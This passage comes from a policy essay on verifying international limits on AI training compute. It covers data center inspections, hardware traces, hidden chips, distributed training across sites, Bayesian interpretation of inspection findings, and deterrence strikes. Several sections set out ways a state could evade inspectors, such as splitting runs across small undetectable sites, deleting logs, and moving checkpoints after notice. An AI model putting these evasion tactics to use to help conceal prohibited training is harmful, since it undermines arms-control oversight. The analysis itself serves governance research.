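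Nuclear inspectors needed outside information too. The IAEA took samples at Turquzabad after it received information about the site, and journalists and researchers drew attention to other sites. Sampling worked best as a way to check a lead. An informant could also direct data center inspectors to a particular hall and week. But those inspectors would have to test the lead against records that the suspect may have edited, whereas the IAEA could test its lead at Turquzabad with cotton swipes and laboratories of its own choosing.

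That independence is especially useful against a host that has prepared. Albright and colleagues report that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. An operator with such a list could adjust its logs and rehearse its staff before the visit, but the list would help much less with finding every particle on a factory floor.

A violator may also keep the best evidence. According to information the IAEA received, Iran stopped its organized weapons work in late 2003, cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces, and kept full records of what it had done. Those records were both valuable and incriminating because they documented the work. A violator would have a similar reason to keep the weights of a prohibited model, since destroying every copy would mean losing the result of the run. At least one copy would therefore probably survive any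 cleaning, but it could be on a drive in any building in the country.

The comparison also assumes a large data center. If a cluster is small enough to truck away along with its records, the empty room will hold no lasting evidence like the uranium dust at a nuclear site. That is a serious weakness under a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

### Could a data center leave a lasting trace?

Some data center hardware already records how much it has been used. Modern flash drives count the total data ever written to them, and the count normally survives erasure. Solar Open's 523 checkpoint saves, at about 1.3 TB each, would have added roughly 700 TB to the drives' counters. If an operator declared only inference but its drives had recorded hundreds of terabytes of writes in the past two months, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the operator was saving. Overwriting the drives to hide the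 data would raise the counts further.

The counters don't show what the data was, and they don't show when the operator wrote it unless someone noted an earlier reading. An operator could also replace the drives or alter the firmware that keeps the count. The counters are useful to check in the first hours of a visit, but defeating them is much easier than removing uranium contamination.

Chips also wear slightly. Transistors slow down after long periods under voltage and heat, so a worn chip has probably been used more heavily than a fresh one. But inspectors couldn't tell from wear whether the chip had been used for a training run or for a year of answering customers' questions. Because individual chips differ, wear would be a rough measure even of total use.

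A manufacturer could make that measure more exact by having each chip permanently burn a fuse after a set number of operations. With one fuse for every 10^19 operations, an H100 at 40% utilization would burn one about every seven hours, or 6,300 in five years of continuous work. Wiping the software would not restore the fuses. But a run of 10^24 FLOP spread evenly over 100,000 chips would burn only one fuse on each, and customers' work would burn fuses too. Inspectors could check the declared work against the total number of burned fuses, much as they would use a sealed electricity meter.

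The stored hashes that Shavit proposed are closer to uranium traces, because they depend on the content of the computation and not only on its size. At the rate in his example, a three-day run of about 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would leave hashes on about 2,600 chips. If the site had 100,000 chips in total, inspectors who examined 114 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that held a hash. An operator that had erased the weights could not explain that hash.

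Cleaning such a site would be expensive. After a 30-day run on the same 10,000 chips, about 9,500 would hold a hash. If the operator couldn't erase the hashes, it would have to get rid of those chips, which would cost about $300 million to replace at 2025 prices. It would also have to explain the gap in its inventory. A chip moved to another building would still hold its hashes, just as the vacuum equipment from Lavisan-Shian still carried its particles.

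The weakness of a designed trace, such as a stored hash, is that it depends on the design working. Uranium sheds dust whoever handles it, and the laboratories that analyze the particles don't have to trust the host's equipment. A stored hash, like an attestation report, is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. Chips already in use would lack the feature unless their makers could add it securely through an update. A government planning a secret run could use older chips or order new ones without it.

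A designed trace could therefore make cleaning slow and expensive for a company that bought its chips from an independent supplier, but it would be a much less convincing safeguard against a state that makes its own chips.

Inspectors would also need a baseline. At Natanz, the IAEA took samples before uranium entered the plant so that it could recognize what was already there. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could likewise record the serial numbers, drive counters and any stored hashes at each large site when the agreement took effect. Without that baseline, an operator could say that the data written to its drives, or an unexplained hash on a secondhand chip, predated the agreement.

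## Chips and training outside the inspected site

A government planning a prohibited training run would have good reason to keep it away from data centers that inspectors are likely to visit. It could use undeclared chips, or send a checkpoint to another site after the inspection notice and resume the run there. It could also spread the run over several sites from the start, so that no single site had enough chips to exceed the limit. In each case, inspectors could make no mistakes and still find nothing while the run continued.

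An inspection that finds no sign of a training run at one site is weaker evidence about the whole country if many chips are missing from the records, or if a run still works well when an operator splits it across several sites.

### Chips that nobody can place

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had located the facilities that hold about 3 million of them, or 15%. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. It traced many more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

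Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips as well, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If each chip matched an H100 and ran at 40% utilization, a million of them would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in about a month. But the bound is loose, because they would also draw more than a gigawatt, which would be very hard to hide at one site. The size of the largest hidden cluster therefore depends as much on how large a site could escape notice as on how many chips are missing.

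### How small a site satellites can find

Cooling equipment usually reveals a data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it, but the building might cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller data centers can use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings, which makes them less noticeable.

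| H100-equivalents | Power | Largest run in 90 days | Cooling visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Towers or chillers too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a container |

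The totals assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

The evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW comes from software that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Four misses are weak evidence for exactly where detection fails, but the cooling equipment is a separate reason to expect detection to become difficult somewhere between 1 and 10 MW.

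Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators could check the larger sites one by one, but there are far more small ones, and other businesses also draw steady power at that scale.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Any site in that range could exceed a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, but even the largest would not reach 10^27 in that time.

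### Training across distant sites

An operator with several small sites could also use them together, with low-communication methods that make the exchanges between sites rarer and smaller. The best known is DiLoCo, which works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps and ends with slightly different weights, θₘ.
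3. Each site sends out the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, usually compressed.
4. The sites average these differences and treat the average, Δ, as if it were a gradient. In the simplest version, the new weights are θ − αΔ, where α is the size of the step.
5. Every site loads the new weights and starts again.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest run of this kind by computation. It trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200s. They alternated between training alone for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. The run took about 5 × 10^23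 FLOP, half the MIRI draft's limit and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the Orion-100B training run used 48 A100s in five US data centers, at about 65% of the speed of centralized training, and calls it the largest decentralized run yet announced. That is true of the model's size, but 48 A100s at 40% utilization would need about two and a half years to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

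Google has tested a newer version of DiLoCo between its own data centers. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The sites exchange the model piece by piece in the background and don't wait for a site that is slow or offline. They can also use different generations of chip.

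#### How much efficiency is lost

Splitting a run among a few large sites seems to make training only slightly less efficient. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that eight separate groups of chips trained models with up to 9 billion weights as well as one cluster did. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from earlier experiments that using eight sites is like losing a third of the computation, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as one cluster to train an equally good model.

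In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, modeled the harder case of a developer that keeps every site below the MIRI draft's registration cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents. He found that the developer could still exceed every proposed limit he examined, up to 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP over a 100-megabit connection would cost about three times as much as in one data center. At 10^26 FLOP, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one trained centrally with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands.

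The lost efficiency makes the resulting model less dangerous, but it doesn't make the run legal, because wasted operations also count toward a FLOP limit.

The scale of training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI doubts it will catch up with the largest centralized runs this decade. Its main reason is that loose networks of volunteers and small companies may not be able to gather enough chips. A government that already owns the chips wouldn't have that problem.

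### What the links would show

An operator that wants to train across several sites in the ordinary way has to build a network that inspectors could hardly overlook. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 US sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers, too little to deter a developer, and at most 5% to the training time.

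Smaller versions are already for sale. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of leased fiber. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the system's capacity as 136 terabits per second.

| How the sites train together | Capacity between sites | What inspectors might find |
|---|---|---|
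| Ordinary training over dedicated fiber | 136 terabits per second in WhiteFiber's system | Leased fiber, a lot of optical equipment, telecom contracts |
| Low-communication training between data centers | 2 to 5 gigabits per second in Google's test | A normal business line with heavy traffic to a few addresses |
| Low-communication training over the internet | 110 megabits per second up and 500 down for Covenant-72B | Possibly regular bursts of traffic |

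A high-capacity network link to another site is becoming weaker evidence of a violation, because lawful operators will have such links too. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the biggest clusters across several buildings. Inspectors would need to ask whether the site at the other end is declared.

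Low-communication training needs no such link. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective against it because an operator can disguise the volume of traffic.

### What one site can reveal about others

Inspectors at a single site can collect leads that satellites can't. For example, they can ask the telecom companies where each leased line ends. A line that runs to a building with no declared computers would be a good reason for a second visit.

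Delivery records may be even more useful. Inspectors who are already counting the chips can compare the serial numbers they find with the manufacturer's shipping list. If the list shows 100,000 H100s and inspectors find 95,000, a training run on the missing 5,000 could exceed the lowest proposed limit within a week, wherever they are. Their serial numbers would go to customs officers, repair centers and inspectors at other sites. Unexpected serial numbers matter too, because they may belong to the million or so chips whose owners nobody has identified. Confirming only the declared chips does not reduce that number.

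Staff travel can suggest where to look for other sites. If technicians from the inspected site kept flying to a town with no declared data center, inspectors could ask what they were installing there. Rahman argues that splitting a run across sites makes leaks more likely, since each site needs people to buy, install and repair the machines. But he rates whistleblower programs as weak against a state, whose staff may be out of reach of any foreign program.

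Software on the inspected machines could directly reveal the rest of the network. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare's cloud storage and downloaded the others' from there. An inspector who found one participant's machines would probably also have found the addresses of the rest and an outside company with records of the traffic.

However, the inspected machines may hold only part of the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a 40-day run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized cluster. They divided the model into seven stages, and no participant held all of it. An inspector who estimated the model's size from the weights on one of those machines would get a figure several times too low.

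### One site or several at once

If inspectors visit suspected sites one after another, the first visit warns operators at the other sites. Operators can erase most stored data within a day, so the second team might arrive too late. They could also move a small cluster before the inspectors arrive, or have it counted at two sites unless the teams compared serial numbers.

Stopping one site may barely slow the run. Suppose eight equal sites share a run using Google's method and one goes idle for an 84-hour inspection. The other seven keep training, and the run falls behind by only about ten and a half hours. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network.

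Teams that arrive at the same time can also compare what they find at each site. If one site's counters show 50 terabytes sent to another, the second site's counters should show 50 terabytes received, and both operators should give the same explanation for the transfer. Neither operator would have time to learn what the other had told the inspectors.

The drawback is that inspecting eight sites on the same morning would take eight qualified teams. It would also use up eight of the 20 challenge inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows in one country. The United States and Russia managed up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces under their last arms treaty, but those were spread over the year.

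Simultaneous visits suit a few large sites that inspectors already suspect, but they can't replace intelligence when the sites are small and unknown. If a run used 50 sites hidden among 10,000 similar buildings, 20 random visits would have less than a 10% chance of reaching one. A tip about a single address would help far more, because inspectors could then trace its cables, purchases and software to the other sites.

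### Whether chip supply can limit what is hidden

Some researchers think governments could limit the number of hidden chips by monitoring chip production. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site and, if that failed, halt production. Hidden capacity would then consist mainly of chips sold before the agreement, and it could only shrink as those chips broke.

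Chips' locations could also be checked remotely. Rahman describes a proposal in which a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. Most chips already in use can't do this. Where chips can, it would be a warning if many of them stopped answering. Rahman also recommends that the MIRI draft require clusters to be registered by memory as well as speed. He calculates that this would force a violator to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. He concludes that chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make distributed runs detectable again.

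The opposing argument is that the amount of computation worth hiding keeps falling. If better algorithms keep cutting it threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A 90-day run would then need 320 H100s, which satellites almost certainly wouldn't find, instead of 32,000, which they should. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It cites a more radical critic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as just distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The run on consumer graphics cards lends some support to his argument, because the proposed registries cover mainly specialized AI chips.

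How fast the bound weakens depends partly on the agreement itself. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. Rahman assumes that progress under such a treaty would slow to 50% a year, in which case the same hundredfold fall would take more than eleven years. But enforcing restrictions on research may be harder than finding chips.

For a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, the supply argument seems stronger for now, because a violator would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and either a site large enough to be seen or a network large enough for word to get out. The argument would become stronger if governments started a registry before millions more chips were sold. At 10^24 FLOP, the skeptics are already right about satellites and power records, and a few hundred missing chips would be enough to leave the question unresolved.

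## How far a result should change the suspicion

Inspectors can rarely prove that a site is innocent or guilty, so the government that asked for the visit has to decide how much the result should change its suspicion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can help. It needs three numbers: how likely a prohibited run seemed before the visit, how often a visit catches a real run, and how often it raises a false alarm at an innocent site. Nobody has measured these rates for data centers, so percentages below without a source are illustrative.

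### An alarm and a clean result

Suppose 20 of 100 suspected data centers have a prohibited run. A visit catches 60% of real runs and raises a false alarm at 5% of sites without one. Inspectors who visited all 100 would raise 12 correct alarms and 4 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance of a run from 20% to 75% (12 in 16). The other 84 sites would get a clean result, but 8 of them would have a run that the inspectors missed, so a clean result lowers the chance from 20% to about 10%.

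If operators can remove evidence before the inspectors enter, the catch rate might fall to 20%. The inspectors would then raise 4 correct alarms and the same 4 false ones, so an alarm would mean only a 50% chance that the suspicion was correct. Of the 92 clean results, 16 would be wrong, so a clean result would leave that chance at about 17%, hardly lower than before the visit.

The starting figure matters just as much. This table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

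| Chance before the visit | Catch rate | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 2% | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% | 30% |

Before an inspection, a government that picked a site at random might put the chance of guilt at 2%, and one with a good informant might put it at 50%. After the same suspicious finding, the first should still think the site is probably innocent, while the second should be almost convinced of its guilt. Inspectors could avoid some arguments by reporting what they found and how often it turns up at innocent sites, and letting each government apply its own starting figure.

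Governments will also be unsure of the catch and false-alarm rates. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes software that accepts a range for each uncertain probability and calculates the highest and lowest possible results. Suppose the starting chance of a run is between 10% and 30%, the catch rate between 20% and 60%, and the false-alarm rate between 2% and 10%. The chance of a run would then be between 18% and 93% after an alarm, and between 4% and 28% after a clean result.

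### Five findings and their innocent explanations

For a single finding, it is easier to work with odds:

odds after the finding = odds before it × (how often it occurs with a run ÷ how often it occurs without one)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The alarm in the first example has a ratio of 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so it raises the odds to 12 to 4, or 75% again. A finding that is equally common at guilty and innocent sites has a ratio of 1 and should not change the suspicion, however odd it looks.

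| Finding | How often with a run / without | 20% rises to | Innocent explanations | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips than declared | 30% / 5% | 60% | Recent deliveries, spares, another tenant's machines, a different way of counting | Match serial numbers to delivery papers and check whether anyone has connected the chips |
| Unexplained power | 40% / 20% | 33% | Inefficient cooling, hot weather, building work, a faulty meter | Meter each hall, trace the cables, switch off the declared machines |
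| Missing logs | 50% / 10% | 56% | A failed disk, routine deletion, a change of software | Ask outside firms for copies and find out when the records disappeared |
| Failed attestation | 30% / 20% | 27% | Old firmware, an expired certificate, a replaced part | Update the chips, query them again, and see whether the failures share fast links |
| A large job stops within an hour of the notice | 90% / 28% | 45% | A hardware fault, planned maintenance, a lawyer's advice to stop work | Watch the operator restart the job |

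An innocent run that failed as often as Meta's largest Llama 3 run would have a 28% chance of stopping in the hour after a notice. A job that stays off is more suspicious, because developers usually restart within about an hour. If 80% of violators but only 5% of innocent operators left the job off for 12 hours, a 12-hour stop would raise the chance of a violation from 20% to 80%. Of these percentages, only the 28% comes from data. An innocent operator could easily restart the job in front of the inspectors, but a violator would have to resume the prohibited run or pass off another job as the one that stopped.

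Extra chips show that a declaration was wrong, which may itself break the agreement. Unexplained power use may add even less to the suspicion than the table suggests. If the government's 20% estimate already reflected satellite images of oversized cooling equipment, a high meter reading mostly confirms what the government already knew. Counting both in full would count the same evidence twice.

How much a missing log should raise suspicion depends on the rules for keeping logs. If operators had to send copies to a neutral holder, logs would rarely be missing at innocent sites. If the share of innocent sites with a missing log fell from 10% to 1%, a missing log would raise the chance that the suspicion is correct to 93%.

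Several findings can also have one cause. A storage failure might stop a job, destroy a log and force servers to restart with old firmware. Multiplying the three ratios in the table would raise the chance from 20% to 86%, even though a single broken system could explain all three findings. Inspectors should ask how often such a failure would happen just after notice of an inspection. They should also expect more false alarms as they add checks. Five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag 23% of innocent sites at least once.

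### Fault or evasion

A mismatch between a record and a repeated computation could be a mistake, a hardware fault or a lie, but known error rates can make some innocent explanations unlikely. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found roughly one to thirty random errors per billion hours of operation for each memory device. At the higher rate, and assuming 40 memory devices per chip, the site with 100,000 H100s would have about 260 errors in 90 days. If the site kept 10 million records and inspectors repeated the computations behind 1,000 of them, they would have less than a 3% chance of picking even one that such an error had spoiled.

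An operator that blamed cosmic rays for several mismatches in that sample would therefore probably be wrong. Better innocent explanations are a mistaken software version or a record that omits which requests the chips processed together, since that grouping can change a model's answers.

Baker and colleagues suggest redoing a computation when the discrepancy is large. A discrepancy caused by a random error in the inspectors' check should disappear the second time, but one caused by an error in the original record will remain, because every correct repetition will disagree with that record. If the discrepancy remains, inspectors could ask the operator to name the fault and reproduce it. For example, if the operator says its servers ran an older version of the software, that version should produce the recorded answer. Random errors should be scattered, so a cluster of mismatches on 2,000 linked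 chips over two weeks would need a specific explanation.

The host may have to reveal more at this stage. An automated check that normally reports only "pass" or "fail" could also list the machines and dates involved, which would narrow the investigation without exposing the model.

Even clear evidence of evasion doesn't settle who was responsible. A customer might hide a run from the cloud company, or a company might hide one from its government. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them sooner than foreign inspectors would. Under that rule, if a cloud company failed to report a job on 20,000 of its own machines, the failure would count against the company. A prompt report would suggest that the customer was responsible, though a government could also let one company take the blame to protect its own project.

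### Refusal, delay and full cooperation

Innocent hosts also have secrets, and Daley's argument about access implies that some would refuse an inspection. A refusal is less suspicious if many innocent hosts would also refuse. These figures again start from a 20% chance.

| Site | Violators who refuse | Innocent hosts who refuse | Chance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, under an agreement | 80% | 5% | 80% |
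| Commercial, no agreement | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Secret military | 90% | 80% | 22% |

An agreement makes refusal more informative by giving innocent hosts fewer reasons to refuse. If a host rejected an ordinary visit, the treaty body could offer neutral inspectors, then an automated check of the logs, then a temporary shutdown that outsiders could confirm from the power supply. A company protecting its trade secrets should be able to accept at least one of these, so rejecting all of them would be much more suspicious than rejecting only the ordinary visit.

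Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from refusal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that a rival that hardens its AI projects and rejects transparency and negotiation, despite a series of escalating measures, would give other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But those measures can include sabotage, and an innocent government whose data centers were under attack would also harden them and distrust foreign visitors. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, and in 2003 the United States invaded in the mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons.

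A delay by the host raises suspicion and makes the later inspection less reliable. Suppose 60% of violators and 30% of innocent hosts would delay. A delay then raises the chance of a violation from 20% to 33%. If the host used the time to remove evidence and the catch rate fell to 20%, a clean result would lower the chance only to 30%, which is still higher than the 20% before the inspection was requested.

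Full cooperation is only mildly reassuring by itself, because a violator that has already moved the run elsewhere can cooperate without exposing it. If 95% of innocent hosts and 60% of violators would cooperate fully, cooperation lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to 14%. Cooperation helps more by giving inspectors full access, which makes them more likely to catch a run and so gives a clean result more weight. Even at the original 60% catch rate, a clean result would lower the chance further, to about 6%. Agreeing to an unexpected request, such as opening a rack the inspectors have just picked, is better evidence than giving a planned tour.

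### Error rates, thresholds and repeat visits

Governments could measure some of these rates before an agreement takes effect. At a cooperative site, one team could secretly start training runs while another tried to find them. If inspectors caught 12 of 20 planted runs, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they inspected 20 innocent sites without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, an alarm would mean a 52% chance of a run instead of 75%. Testing individual instruments is cheaper, but measuring their false-alarm rates would take much longer recordings than Kimpson's. A cooperative company may also be worse at hiding a run than a government would be.

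Negotiators would next have to agree on how much evidence justifies each response. Daley would have the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. In the simplest case, a government should act when the chance of a run exceeds this threshold:

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing a run)

If acting on a false suspicion is as bad as failing to act on a true one, action is justified once the suspicion is more than 50% likely to be true. If acting on a false suspicion is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. A mistaken request for clarification does little harm, so it needs only weak evidence, while a penalty needs much stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent consultative commission, which some arms control treaties have used to clear up misunderstandings before they become accusations. When its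 findings are unclear, the IAEA often has a nuclear facility's entire physical inventory taken again. Data center inspectors could recount every chip and add up the chip-hours again.

Agreed limits on unexplained faults would make it harder to dismiss each one as bad luck. If an honest site averaged two a month, and the faults were independent, seven or more would occur in less than 0.5% of months. A violator that knew the limit was seven could add three a month and usually stay under it. Over a year, though, the total would be about 60 instead of 24, so the agreement should set a yearly limit as well. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to discourage a state from building up a large violation out of small doubtful ones.

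Repeat visits help most when their errors are independent. Starting from a 20% chance of a violation, two independent alarms would raise it to 97%, and three independent clean results would lower it to about 2%. But a violator that fooled the first team may fool the next in the same way. If the 60% catch rate means that inspectors always catch 60% of violators and never catch the other 40%, no number of clean visits could lower the chance below about 9%. A second visit should therefore use different methods, such as a power meter where the first team relied on logs.

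### If a state uses the result to justify an attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case with strikes on its data centers. The threat is also supposed to give rivals the leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone when deciding whether to attack.

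In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also reports attacks in the Gulf. A state that attacked after every alarm in the example above would hit an innocent site one time in four, or one time in two if operators could remove evidence first. The attack would also destroy much of the evidence that could show whether the state had been right, and a copy of the weights might survive elsewhere.

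A clean result might not prevent an attack either. A government that thought missing a run was nine times as bad as attacking wrongly would attack if it put the chance of a run above 10%. The clean result in the first example leaves the chance just below that, and the one after evidence removal leaves it well above. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes the same pressure to attack. A state that fears permanent domination may prefer to strike first, and its rival, expecting this, has a reason to strike even sooner. In the essay's hypothetical example, the United States mistakes a Chinese stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when China is preparing a national cloud service. Inspectors could help prevent that error by checking whether the chips were still in their boxes.

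MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the reasoning is circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over activity it can't yet observe to win the inspections that would let it observe that activity. MIRI also doubts that anyone could reliably detect the red line Hendrycks has suggested, fully automated AI research, in time to respond. It prefers earlier limits, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. These limits suit an inspection much better because inspectors can count chips. West Point's Modern War Institute likewise questions whether rivals would recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

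Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposal would at least add warnings, gradual steps and inspections to a contest in which states would threaten sabotage anyway. They add that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and that inspections could also support earlier red lines. This is a fair defense of inspections and of responding in small, reversible steps. It does less to justify a strike, because a gradual approach doesn't make the final piece of evidence more reliable.

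The smaller steps may not remain available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Inspections would help each side see the other's work, but they would also give a potential attacker a detailed map of the site. Baker and colleagues note that fear of becoming a target didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from sharing the locations of their nuclear bases. But both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking those bases was far riskier than attacking a commercial data center would be.

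Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, suggest relying less on preventive attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less by missing a run. If missing a run became only as bad as a wrongful attack, the threshold for attacking would rise from 10% to 50%, and either clean result in the example would be enough to keep the government from attacking.
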